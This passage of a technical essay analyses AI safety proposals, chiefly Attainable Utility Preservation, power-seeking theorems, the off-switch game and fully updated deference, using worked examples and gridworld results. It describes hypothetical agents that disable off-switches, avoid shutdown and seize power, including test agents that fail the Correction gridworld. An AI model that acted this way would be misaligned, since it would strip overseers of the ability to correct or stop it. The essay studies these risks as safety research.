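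A small sample may also miss the disagreement altogether. If one goal in a hundred favours shutdown and a designer draws thirty random goals, the default number in the 2019 gridworlds, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of them favours it.

An uncertain agent acts on the average over its hypotheses, so counting the goals that favor gaining power doesn't settle what it will do. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which gaining power, measured by average attainable utility, is a detour for most reward functions. Suppose an agent has three equally likely hypotheses about its objective. Under two of them it loses 0.1 by expanding, and under the third it gains 0.5. The agent expands because the average change is a gain of 0.1, even though expanding is worse under two of the three hypotheses. It would still have a reason to ask first, since learning which hypothesis is true would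 raise its expected gain by about 0.067. The majority and the average rarely disagree like this when values are random and independent and one side has many more outcomes than the other, but they easily could under a prior with a few high-stakes hypotheses.

### Adding the opposite of every goal

If random goals agree too much, a designer might try pairing each goal $R$ with its negation $-R$. The two rank all outcomes in opposite orders, so it seems that any action that is good under one should be bad under the other.

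This does not work in the running example. An agent pursuing $-R$ wants the outcome with the lowest value of $R$, and the expected lowest of $k$ independent uniform values is $1/(k+1)$. The average attainable utility of the negated goals is therefore $-1/2$ after damage, $-1/3$ after waiting and $-1/5$ after expanding. Expanding is better than waiting by 2/15, the same margin as for the original goals. It also doesn't lower the attainable utility of any individual negated goal, since having more outcomes to choose from can only help an agent find one with a low value of $R$.

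More generally, adding the negations amounts to drawing more goals from the same distribution. If $R$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so is $1-R$, and $-R$ is $1-R$ shifted down by 1, which doesn't affect any choice. Turner and Tadepalli make the same point about agents that minimise their utility. Minimising $u$ is the same as maximising $-u$, so the counting argument applies to them too. In the shutdown example, a negated goal favours shutdown if the original ranked it last, which again happens with probability $1/(n+1)$.

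If shutting down leads to one outcome and continuing leads to exactly one other, the better action under $R$ is the worse one under $-R$, unless the two outcomes have equal reward. But by the measure used here, an action that commits the agent to a single outcome gives it no more power than shutting down does.

### Why uncertainty need not lead to deference

The best-known argument that uncertainty makes an agent defer to people is the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. An agent is considering an action but does not know its value to a human, $U$. It can act immediately, do nothing for a value of 0, or defer by proposing the action and leaving its off-switch working. If it defers, the human allows the action when $U$ is positive and switches the agent off otherwise. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the argument, the agent has an incentive to keep the off-switch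 because the human's decision to use it is evidence that continuing was bad by the agent's own standards.

Stuart Russell gives a numerical example. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and believes that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking immediately is worth 10 on average. If the assistant defers to Alice, she approves the booking 60 per cent of the time, and it is then worth 30 on average. Deferring is therefore worth 18, which is 8 more than booking immediately.

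All of that gain comes from the 40 per cent of cases where Alice would refuse. Suppose instead that the value lies anywhere between 10 and 60. The assistant is still very uncertain, but now booking and deferring are both worth 35, and it gains nothing by keeping the off-switch. If Alice sometimes refuses by mistake, deferring is worse than booking.

An agent whose prior consists of random goals has little or no reason to let a human stop it from gaining power. In the running example, $U$ is the attainable utility of expanding minus that of waiting. This difference is never negative, so the agent has no reason to let anyone stop it. In the shutdown example with 99 other outcomes, $U$ is sometimes negative, but deferring is worth only 0.0001, and a human who occasionally switches the agent off by mistake would more than cancel that benefit.

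*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion in a model where the human sends the agent a signal about their preferences. The agent never disables its off-switch when the human is fully rational, but when the human's rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The altered hotel example shows why uncertainty isn't sufficient.

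Deference can fail even when the agent's hypotheses disagree in the right way. In the original hotel example, if Alice gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, deferring is worth $18 - 26e$, so the assistant does better by booking without consulting her once $e$ exceeds about 0.31. The calculation also assumes that the assistant maximises expected value, and free information never makes such an agent worse off in expectation. Agents that give bad outcomes more weight than their probability warrants may turn down free evidence because it could mislead them.

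Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out, as *The Veto Variable* notes, that an agent with another source of the same information may prefer to disable its off-switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide. The random-goal agent in the running example does much the same in the delayed game, securing its options first because it is sure it will hear the true objective later.

#### Fully updated deference

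The problem of fully updated deference concerns what happens as an agent learns more. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded. CHAI's approach is to build agents that are uncertain about human preferences. MIRI objects that an agent that defers only to learn would do better to observe people until they have nothing more to teach it, and then act on its own conclusions, since asking them would no longer have any value.

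An agent may have a good reason to stop obeying before then. *The Veto Variable* also discusses work by Milli and colleagues, who found that when the human is not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on the preferences it infers can serve the human better than one that follows instructions literally. The agent gains less from obedience as its inferences become more accurate.

Defenders of value uncertainty reply that if the agent has correctly learned what people want, people have no need to correct it. If it has learned something else, its prior or learning method is at fault, which would be a problem in any design. Critics answer that this sets aside the hardest part, which is writing down a learning procedure that would give the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers hoped that an agent willing to accept correction would spare them that work. Both sides can accept the mathematics,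 but they disagree about whether a wrong prior is an ordinary engineering problem or the normal case. The critics' position seems stronger if the prior is made of random goals, because nobody proposed those as a description of human values.

The example in Astral Codex Ten illustrates how an agent can be uncertain about the wrong thing. The AI intends to cover the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, but isn't sure which colour that is. It has a reason to ask about colours but not about paperclips, because every hypothesis it holds involves making them. Similarly, the random-goal agent is highly uncertain about the final outcome, but it is fully updated on the usefulness of power before it has observed anyone.

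### Whether real objectives resemble random ones

The counting argument covers all relabellings of a goal, most of which people would never write down. Pac-Man's ordinary score increases as the player eats dots, but a typical relabelling would give the game's possible screens numbers that follow no rule. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some relabellings are more likely than others to be used in practice.

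A weaker version of the counting argument can still work when goals are simpler. Turner and Tadepalli consider the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, with a reward that adds a fixed amount for each key, sword, torch and amulet the player holds at the end. A relabelling rearranges only these four amounts, and each resulting goal is one a designer might plausibly choose. The first room contains only a key. If the key has the highest value, swapping its value with that of the sword, the torch or the amulet produces a goal that favours leaving the room. At least three times as many relabellings therefore favour leaving as favour staying.

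However, the result depends on which goals are allowed. If every item has a negative value, rearranging the four values never produces a goal that rewards collecting anything. An agent with such a goal might still lose nothing by gaining power, because an agent that can collect items can often discard them later. It would lose only if gaining power left it unable to discard them.

#### Thorstad's objections

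Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that power-seeking theorems do not support the conclusion that AI agents are likely to disempower humanity. One of his objections is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agent. He compares this to predicting whether someone will help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the correct moral values among these options would favour something other than helping her, but this is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person not to help.

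He also asks what "most" could mean for a particular agent. An agent maximises expected reward given its own beliefs about the reward function, and what it would do if those beliefs were relabelled doesn't affect its behaviour. The claim could instead be about designers, who might easily have given the agent a relabelled reward function, but that would require an argument that designers are so likely to go wrong.

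These are serious objections to using the theorems to predict how real AI systems will behave. They are much weaker objections to applying the theorems to AUP's auxiliary goals, because in the gridworlds the designer drew the goals at random and every relabelling was as likely as the original. If an agent adopted those goals as its hypotheses, the counting argument would describe its beliefs. Thorstad's point would then become an objection to the hypothesis reading of AUP, because a prior under which helping an old lady and murdering her are equally likely to be what people want is a very poor prior about people.

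Another of Thorstad's arguments shows that the result depends heavily on how a model divides outcomes into states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which the agent can enter but never leave, and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most goals favour entering it. One can reply that a sensible agent would value the states in Dreamland similarly because they are so alike, but this abandons the assumption that every relabelling counts equally. Or one can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case providing one would be an easy remedy for the supposed danger.

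In the shutdown example, suppose that continuing leaves three outcomes open and that the model splits shutdown into $k$ outcomes. The share of random goals that favour shutdown is then $k/(k+3)$, which rises from a quarter when $k$ is 1 to three-quarters when $k$ is 9. This rise comes only from the designer describing being off in more detail. The nested case is more robust because dividing the outcomes more finely never makes a goal favour waiting, as long as expanding keeps every outcome that waiting offers.

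Thorstad also distinguishes between power being useful for many goals and an agent pursuing it, let alone pursuing it to the point of catastrophe. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In the terms used here, his goal depends on how he gets his options as well as on which options he has. The running example assumes that no goals are of this kind.

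In his later paper, Thorstad adds that a system trained on a vast amount of human writing is unlikely to end up with a crude or arbitrary objective. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, it refused and explained why. The answer is evidence that the model can represent the objection, but much weaker evidence about what an agent built on such a model would do when it had something to gain.

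#### What philosophers have found since

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited version of the claim. He asks what an agent would tend to do if we knew nothing about its final goals, and represents that ignorance by a random utility function over outcomes. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes must be as likely as any rearrangement of it, and no range of utilities may be ruled out in advance. The uniform goals in the running example meet both requirements. Unlike Turner and colleagues, Tarsney does not assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, so his results cover a wider range of goals.

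He concludes that the idea of power as a generally useful means contains "at least an element of truth", but that it may not predict much. In many situations, we can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. In an invented example, an agent can either take outcome A for certain or choose between two gambles. One gamble gives B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4, and the other reverses those probabilities. If the agent's goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in some order, two-thirds of the orders favour gambling. If the values are 10, 10 and 0, two-thirds favour taking A. Gambling gives the agent more options than taking A, but whether it is better depends on the kind of goal the agent has. The relabelling argument doesn't apply here because swapping labels can't turn a certain outcome into a gamble.

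Tarsney thinks the tendency is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The running example suggests why. If an agent can bring about any outcome for certain, its options are at least as good as any alternative under every goal that depends only on the outcome, as in the nested case. Random goals agree most about absolute or near-absolute power, which is also the kind people have most reason to worry about.

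Gallow, another philosopher, studied an agent whose desires are drawn at random. According to Thorstad's summary, he found that such an agent tends to favour only preserving its options, preserving its current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow doubts that disempowering people would always preserve options, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Taking over a society would then be more like the shutdown example than the running one, because the agent would gain some outcomes and lose others. But the calculation for the shutdown example shows that losing a few outcomes hardly matters to a random-goal agent if it gains enough others.

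#### Goals that depend on how the agent gets there

Some of this agreement comes from treating an outcome as the same outcome however the agent reached it. Suppose instead that A after waiting and A after expanding count as different outcomes, with independent values. There are now two outcomes on the waiting side and four on the expanding side. A third of random goals favour waiting, and asking first is worth

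$$\frac{6}{7} - \frac{4}{5} = \frac{2}{35} \approx 0.057$$

If each choice led to the same number $m$ of distinct histories, half of the goals would favour each side. The goals would then disagree as often as possible, with no overall tendency to favour power. Asking would still be worth only $m/((m+1)(2m+1))$, which is about 0.005 when $m$ is 100. With so many random values on each side, the best history after expanding and the best after waiting would both have values close to 1, so choosing the wrong side would lose very little.

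A single well-chosen hypothesis gives the agent far more reason to ask or wait than random goals do. Suppose that, in the earlier version where goals depend only on the final outcome, there is also a 10 per cent chance that people object to the expansion itself, which lowers the value of expanding by 0.5 whatever the outcome. Without asking, the agent still expands, for an expected value of 0.75 against 0.667 for waiting. If it first asks whether people object, it can wait when they do, and its expected value rises to about 0.787. Asking therefore adds 0.037, roughly 370 times as much as asking about random goals adds in the shutdown example with 99 other outcomes. If the chance of an objection rises above about 27 per cent, the agent waits even when it cannot ask. Such objections could come from hypotheses that count people's own ability to get what they want, but not from independent random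 values for the agent's final outcomes.

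## What changes when gains in ability are penalised as well as losses

Gaining power is rarely bad for a randomly chosen goal, yet AUP penalises gains in ability as heavily as losses. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out this mismatch in 2018, when Turner published the original proposal, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. To Shah, the proposal's motivation sounded like the familiar idea of making an agent risk-averse and uncertain about its utility function, but the method felt nothing like that, especially because it penalised increases in the ability to pursue other goals.

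Turner did not defend AUP as a form of uncertainty about values. When Shah suggested that parts of the proposal came close to value learning, Turner replied that the method needs no value learning as an input. In the 2018 post, Turner instead gives separate reasons for penalising losses and gains in ability. Turning the planet into paperclips uses up resources that other goals would need, which Turner calls opportunity cost. Developing a powerful general-purpose optimisation algorithm helps with almost every goal, which Turner calls instrumental convergence. Both count as impact because they change what the agent could achieve, compared with doing nothing.

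That explains what AUP measures, but not whether a risk-averse agent that was unsure of its objective would ever avoid a gain in ability.

### Risk aversion over possible rewards

Shah's example of the familiar idea was *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats the reward function a designer writes down as evidence about the true one. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function gives it no sensible value. A robot that takes the reward function literally may drive through lava.

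The reward for a path $\xi$ is $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi$ lists features of the path, such as how much grass it crosses, and $w$ gives each feature a weight. Alice writes down weights $\tilde w$. The robot then works out how probable it is that the true weights are $w$:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(w)\,\frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature list of the behaviour that Alice's weights produce in the world she designed them for. The number $\beta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards, and $Z(w)$ stops weights from looking probable merely because they rate every behaviour highly. The robot looks for true objectives that would make Alice's choice a good one in the world she had in mind. That world contains no lava, so her choice gives no evidence about the weight on lava, and the robot remains unsure whether lava is harmless or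 terrible.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this uncertainty is wasted if the robot maximises expected reward, because that amounts to planning with the average weights. They have it sample several weight vectors $w_i$ and choose the path with the best worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \min_i\, w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

A path through lava is terrible under at least one sample, so the robot goes around. It avoided lava in simulated maps with 5 per cent lava, even when it had no lava detector and was working from raw observations. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The labels are not a linear function of the raw observations, which made it harder for the robot to infer suitable weights and judge how unsure to be about them.

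The worst case depends on what the robot compares each path with. If one option's features are all set to zero, the robot picks that option unless the alternative is better under every sampled weight vector. Of the reference points Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the starting state is the closest to AUP's no-op baseline, and it makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. Comparing with the average features from training worked best, perhaps because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

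Suppose that the random goals in the running example are the agent's hypotheses and that it compares each choice with waiting. (This and the other calculations on the example are illustrations that don't come from any of the papers.) Damage can be very bad, since A may be worth almost nothing and B almost 1. Expanding never lowers attainable utility, so its worst case is a change of zero. A worst-case planner would therefore avoid damage but have no reason to avoid expanding, and even a tiny task reward would be enough to make it expand. Shah is right that aversion to risk over the sampled goals justifies penalising losses but not gains.

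Some kinds of risk aversion do discourage expansion, though for a poor reason. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes an agent that samples possible reward weights and is penalised where the resulting rewards have high variance. In the running example, expanding raises attainable utility by 2/15 on average, with a variance of 17/450, because half of the goals gain nothing and the others gain different amounts. An agent that subtracted $k$ times this variance from the average gain would refuse to expand if $k$ were above about 3.5, even though expanding is no worse than waiting under any of its hypotheses.

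Worst-case planning is also too cautious at times. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, because it cannot rule out that the gold is bad. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving this problem. The 2023 method asks questions and uses the answers to update its probabilities for the true reward, whereas AUP has no step that could use an answer.

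### Four ways to count a change in ability

The change in the attainable utility of goal $i$ is $x_i = Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)$. AUP subtracts the absolute value of $x_i$, but a designer could instead subtract only the losses, only the gains, or $x_i$ itself. The table gives the average penalty under each rule in the running example, before scaling. "Swap" is the option that closes B but opens C and D.

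| Penalty | Subtracted for each goal | Damage | Swap | Expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-only | $\max(-x_i, 0)$ | 1/6 | 1/20 | 0 |
| Signed | $x_i$ | −1/6 | 1/12 | 2/15 |
| Absolute (AUP) | $\lvert x_i\rvert$ | 1/6 | 11/60 | 2/15 |
| Gain-only | $\max(x_i, 0)$ | 0 | 2/15 | 2/15 |

An agent penalised only for losses of ability has reason to protect the abilities it has, and it can gain more without penalty. The same is true of an agent with the capped future-task bonus.

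A signed penalty makes power bad in itself, so the agent will give up primary reward to have less of it. Dividing the figure for damage by the scale of 2/3 gives −0.25, so at the default penalty weight of 0.67 the agent would sacrifice up to about 0.17 of primary reward to do damage. A signed penalty also lets gains for some goals cancel losses to others, which is why the swap scores better than expanding even though it closes off B.

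Gains and losses can also cancel over time. An agent with a signed penalty could gain power, use it for its task and then recover much of the penalty by destroying what it had gained. The 2018 post proves that using absolute values prevents this. Each step adds a penalty of zero or more, so no later action can reduce the total.

One later variant of AUP penalises only gains in the agent's ability to earn its own reward. This agent avoids acquiring power but is not penalised for losing it, so it would break a vase for even the smallest task reward.

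AUP is the only one of the four that discourages both expanding (a scaled penalty of 0.2) and causing damage (0.25). It treats the abilities the agent would have if it did nothing as the right amount, and these may differ from the abilities it has now. In 2018 a commenter asked Turner whether AUP would penalise an agent for seizing control from people about to put it in a box, which keeps its abilities intact, or for going into the box, which reduces them. Turner answered that seizing control would get the heavier penalty, because the agent ends up in the box if it does nothing.

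### The absolute value as pessimism

There is a way to read AUP as risk aversion after all, but the risk concerns something other than which goal is correct. For any list of numbers,

$$-\sum_i |x_i| = \min_{\sigma_i \in \{-1,+1\}} \sum_i \sigma_i x_i$$

The minimum on the right ranges over every choice of plus or minus sign for each number. The sum is smallest when every positive $x_i$ gets a minus sign and every negative one gets a plus sign. If an action raises one attainable utility by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.2, the worst signs give $-0.3 - 0.2 = -0.5$, which is minus the sum of the absolute values.

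The AUP reward can therefore be written as

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = \min_{\sigma}\left[R(s,a) + \frac{\lambda}{\text{scale}}\sum_i \sigma_i x_i\right]$$

A plus sign means that it is good for the agent to be able to achieve goal $i$, perhaps because people will later ask it to. A minus sign means that the ability is harmful, perhaps because the agent would use it to escape correction. AUP in effect treats the signs as unknown and evaluates each action using the signs that give it the lowest score.

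The disagreement about power in AUP comes from the signs. With all plus signs, expanding is better than waiting, and with all minus signs it is worse. The sampled goals hardly disagree. They only determine the size of each $x_i$, while the signs determine whether a change in ability counts as help or harm. The formula has no uncertainty over utility functions in the sense Shah was looking for, but it does match a worst case over $2^{30}$, or about a billion, sign patterns when there are thirty auxiliary goals.

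The identity is simple algebra and does not show that an AUP agent has beliefs about signs. Turner and colleagues do not present AUP this way.

Averaging over the signs could not produce the same penalty. Suppose one action raises every attainable utility by 0.1 and another lowers each of them by 0.1. Under any fixed probabilities for the signs, a penalty for the first action means an equal reward for the second. AUP penalises both, because it uses the worst signs for each action separately.

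This affects whether an agent benefits from asking about the signs. Suppose it maximises expected value and thinks the signs are equally likely to be all plus or all minus. Changes in its ability then have zero expected value, so it would expand for any positive task reward, however small. But it has much to gain from learning the signs. With the scaled changes of 0.2 and 0.25, a penalty weight of 1 and no task reward, it would expand if the answer were plus and do damage if it were minus. Its expected value would be $(0.2 + 0.25)/2 = 0.225$, compared with zero if it cannot ask.

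The AUP agent instead handles the disagreement about power by waiting, which guarantees zero whatever the signs are. It has no option to ask, and even if someone added one, its pessimism could make the answer look worthless. With many goals, some pattern of signs counts ability as harmful for the goals that expanding helps and as good for the goals that damage hurts. Waiting is still the best choice under that pattern, so the agent cannot be sure of gaining anything from learning the signs. If it knew that all the signs were the same, an answer would guarantee it at least 0.2.

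### The penalty weight as a belief

One can take the penalty weight literally as a measure of doubt about the primary reward, though Turner and colleagues meant this only loosely. The agent then has another way to be uncertain about power. Suppose there is a probability $m$ that the true objective includes a penalty for changing the agent's abilities, with a weight of $\Lambda$. Otherwise the primary reward is correct. If $P$ is the scaled AUP penalty for an action, the expected reward is

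$$(1-m)R + m(R - \Lambda P) = R - m\Lambda P$$

This is the AUP reward with $\lambda = m\Lambda$. An agent that learns nothing more before it acts behaves exactly like an AUP agent with that fixed penalty weight.

The agent would behave differently if it could ask whether the true objective penalises changes in ability. Suppose that expanding earns 0.2 more primary reward than waiting and has a scaled penalty of 0.2. There is a 10 per cent chance that the true objective includes the penalty, with a weight of 6.7, so $\lambda = 0.1 \times 6.7 = 0.67$. Without asking, the agent expands, for an expected gain of $0.2 - 0.67 \times 0.2 = 0.066$. If it asks, it expands in the 90 per cent of cases where there is no penalty and waits in the rest, because expanding would then be worth $0.2 - 6.7 \times 0.2 = -1.14$. Its expected gain is then $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, so asking raises its expected gain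 by 0.114.

Many different beliefs lead to the same penalty weight:

| Chance that a penalty applies ($m$) | Its weight if it does ($\Lambda$) | Resulting $\lambda$ | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 0.034 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 0.67 | 0.114 |
| 0.01 | 67 | 0.67 | 0.132 |

An AUP agent expands in every row because its choice depends only on $\lambda$. The value of asking depends on whether the designer is sure of a small penalty or suspects a large one, and multiplying $m$ by $\Lambda$ loses that information. AUP as written also doesn't include an option to ask.

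In the random-goal case, the agent could safely expand its abilities first and ask later. When gains are penalised too, it needs to ask first, because the possible objection is to the expansion itself.

Designers can set $\lambda$ without estimating how likely the primary reward is to be wrong. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. A value found this way depends partly on how much ability the task requires the agent to gain or lose, so it is not a measure of the designer's doubt about the primary reward. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes a method that adjusts $\lambda$ during use, in response to observed losses.

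### Keeping the agent correctable

Turner and colleagues penalise gains so that people remain able to correct the agent, a reason that has little to do with the agent's uncertainty. They acknowledge that the choice seems confusing at first, since nobody minds if the agent gets better at pursuing the correct objective. But suppose the agent predicts that people will shut it down if it does nothing. Hiding in the factory would then increase its attainable utility for almost every goal, and a loss-only penalty would not discourage this.

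The agent is meant to accept shutdown without having a reason to shut itself down. A signed penalty fails the second requirement because it rewards the agent for giving up its abilities. A gain-only penalty meets both requirements but allows damage. Using the absolute value of the change in ability penalises the agent for resisting a shutdown that is already coming, and also for causing one that would not otherwise happen.

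Turner and colleagues tested this in an ablation study, which changes one part of a method at a time to see what each part contributes. They used five gridworlds. The agent must leave the crate alone in Options and the pacing person alone in Damage. In Correction, it will be shut down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch. In Offset, it must not put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. In Interference, it must not block a pallet on its way to a person.

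| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Loss-only AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP learned without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
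| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Primary reward only | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Loss-only AUP ignores gains but is otherwise identical to the full version, and the results differ in only one of the five worlds, Correction. There, the loss-only agent disables the off-switch because avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce its ability to achieve any of the auxiliary goals. Relative reachability, which also penalises only losses, fails for the same reason. Penalising gains as well as losses therefore does what its designers intended, but the evidence comes from a single small world that they created for this study.

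#### Why one step is too short

The version learned without a model uses the absolute value and still disables the off-switch. Its penalty compares acting now with waiting one step, on the assumption that the agent then pursues the auxiliary goal as well as it can. For almost any goal, an agent that waits does best by disabling the switch at the next step. The agent therefore stays on in both cases, so the penalty for disabling the switch now is tiny.

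Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent remains on. Disabling the switch immediately gives an attainable utility of $1/(1-\gamma)$, while waiting first gives $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, a difference of only 1. The difference from being shut down would be $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the default discount factor of 0.996.

Their solution is to look further ahead. The planning agents simulate taking an action and then doing nothing until the ninth step, and compare the result with doing nothing throughout. An agent that disables the switch is still on at the ninth step, whereas one that does nothing is off, so the penalty is large. Comparing with the starting state still fails, because the agent was on at the start and staying on counts as little change.

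The learned version left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1. With $\lambda$ that high, an agent in these worlds never reaches its goal, so an agent that behaved well in Correction would be useless elsewhere.

#### The cost of caution in both directions

In Correction, an agent cannot both reach its goal and leave the off-switch alone, so the best possible result is that it does nothing and lets people turn it off. Turner and colleagues regard this tendency towards passivity as an advantage because it doesn't depend on a correct model of human preferences. Shah's main criticism of the 2018 proposal was that passivity is easy to get. Utilities in that version ranged from 0 to 1, so a flat penalty of 1.01 for any action would have satisfied almost every requirement in the post while ensuring that the agent never acted.

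In the 2018 post, Turner hoped that AUP would also make agents sensitive to people's approval. Being shut down changes almost every attainable utility, so an action that makes shutdown more likely incurs a penalty, and the agent should avoid actions people would object to. Shah replied that if nearly every action makes people slightly more likely to turn the agent off, the agent may be unable to do anything. Turner conceded that the incentive might be too restrictive and said he went back and forth on whether it was good.

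Krakovna raised a different problem with penalising gains. Something that turns the agent off may be a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove. Both produce the same changes in attainable utility, so AUP cannot distinguish them. An agent uncertain about what people wanted could ask them which it was.

### A signed penalty in two gridworlds

The 2019 study did not include a signed penalty. Turner and colleagues tested one in Options and Damage (2022), and it led to the same policies as standard AUP.

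This result is surprising because wedging the crate into a corner ought to reduce the agent's average ability to achieve random goals, and a signed penalty would reward that reduction. In Damage, the formulas may agree because bumping into the person removes them from the board, which might make it easier for the agent to move around. Both formulas would then penalise the collision. But this doesn't account for the crate, and Turner and colleagues report the match without explaining it. They used a single, small penalty weight of 0.01 and multiplied the task reward by $1-\gamma$, or 0.004, because the agent could keep collecting it after reaching the goal.

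The result does not show that the absolute value is unnecessary. The two formulas might produce the same behaviour even in a world with an off-switch, because both penalise an agent for avoiding shutdown. A better test would let the agent easily destroy its own options, as "damage" does in the running example. The signed agent should then destroy them even when its task gives it no reason to, while the AUP agent should not. The 2022 paper calls the choice between signed, loss-only and absolute penalties "more of an art than a science".

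## Whose ability counts: the agent's or people's

Penalising gains in ability can stop an agent from hiding in the factory to escape shutdown, but the penalty still measures only what the agent could do. The agent won't pursue the auxiliary goals, so anyone who wants one of them achieved will have to pursue it themselves in the world the agent leaves.

Scoring each goal by the agent's own ability to achieve it makes gaining power look good under nearly any candidate for the true objective. For example, an agent that had seized every hospital and parliament could make people healthy and free if it tried, so the seizure raises the attainable utility of health and freedom. The calculation assumes, for each goal, that the agent will use its power to pursue that goal.

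In Turner's illustration of the problem, one person builds a settlement, and a rival captures it, fortifies it and hires guards. The rival could still give the builder everything the builder wanted from the land, if only by leaving, but the builder can do very little with it.

To measure the builder's position, one has to fix what the rival will actually do. Write $V_i(\pi_H, \pi_A)$ for the expected value of goal $i$ when people follow the plan $\pi_H$ and the agent follows the policy $\pi_A$. The two kinds of ability are then

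$$\text{agent's ability} = \max_{\pi_A} V_i(\pi_H, \pi_A), \qquad \text{people's ability} = V_i(\pi_H^{(i)}, \pi_A)$$

where $\pi_H^{(i)}$ is the plan people would follow if goal $i$ were theirs. The agent's ability lets the agent's behaviour change from goal to goal. People's ability holds it fixed, so power that the agent will spend on something else counts for nothing.

### Why limiting the agent should protect people

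In 2020 Krakovna and Turner disagreed about which kind of ability AUP should preserve. Turner had proposed a version whose only auxiliary goal is the agent's own reward. Krakovna preferred random goals, because they should cover the outcomes that matter to people reasonably well. The agent's own reward usually wouldn't, since a designer who had written down what people want wouldn't need a penalty. Krakovna's argument is close to the hypothesis reading of AUP.

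Turner replied that an event affects people by changing *their* attainable utility, and the agent is not one of them. People themselves have to stay able to do what they want, and it isn't enough for the agent to stay able to do it. But this reply also counts against using random goals, because AUP scores those by the agent's ability too.

Shah then argued that if a catastrophe is a collapse in people's ability to pursue their goal, a penalty meant to prevent one should apply to changes in that ability. AUP instead penalizes changes in the AI's ability to pursue its own goal, which is assumed to differ from people's. Shah asked why limiting the AI's ability should protect people's ability.

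Shah could see one possible answer. Both abilities might depend on how much power the agent has, and as long as it has little, everyone else can pursue their goals about as well as they could without it. He agreed that keeping the agent's power low would probably work, but he doubted that penalising changes in its ability to earn its own reward would keep it low, unless the penalty was so strong that the agent did nothing.

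### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture had already linked the agent's power to people's safety. According to the conjecture, goals that don't match what people want tend to have optimal policies that lead to catastrophe, because such goals give an agent an incentive to seek power. A catastrophe here means anything that destroys people's ability to get what they want.

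The argument starts from competition for control over the future. Such control helps with most goals, most goals give no weight to what others want, and beyond some point an agent can gain more only by taking it from others. Two agents with the same reward function can still compete. If each is rewarded for its own power, each does better by removing the other.

Turner's argument also depends on people being all right if they keep control. Much of what people value adds up across places and times, so a disaster in one place need not spoil what happens elsewhere. People with energy, time and competence can also usually build something better. On this view, people's ability to realise their values is fairly robust, even if those values are hard to specify.

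AUP uses the conjecture in reverse. If catastrophes come from seeking power, an agent with no incentive to gain power shouldn't cause one, even if it knows nothing about people. The auxiliary goals need not resemble human values, which is the strongest reason to read them as detectors of power. Turner acknowledges that a penalty that ignores what an agent would do with its power also holds back an agent that would have used it well, for instance to stop a dangerous AI system built by someone else.

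The reverse inference requires more than the conjecture claims. Goals that *tend* to cause catastrophe through power-seeking may sometimes cause it in other ways. Turner gives the examples of an agent that values harming people for its own sake and an AI system that mismanages a power grid and sets off a nuclear war. Krakovna was not convinced that such cases are a minor exception. The global catastrophes people already worry about, such as pandemics and accidental nuclear war, don't require anyone to take over the world.

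Her counterexample is an AI system that designs new viruses in a synthetic biology laboratory and accidentally releases one that kills most or all life on Earth. If the pandemic makes the system no better at earning its reward, a penalty for getting better at earning it would discourage the system from reading biology textbooks but not from causing the pandemic.

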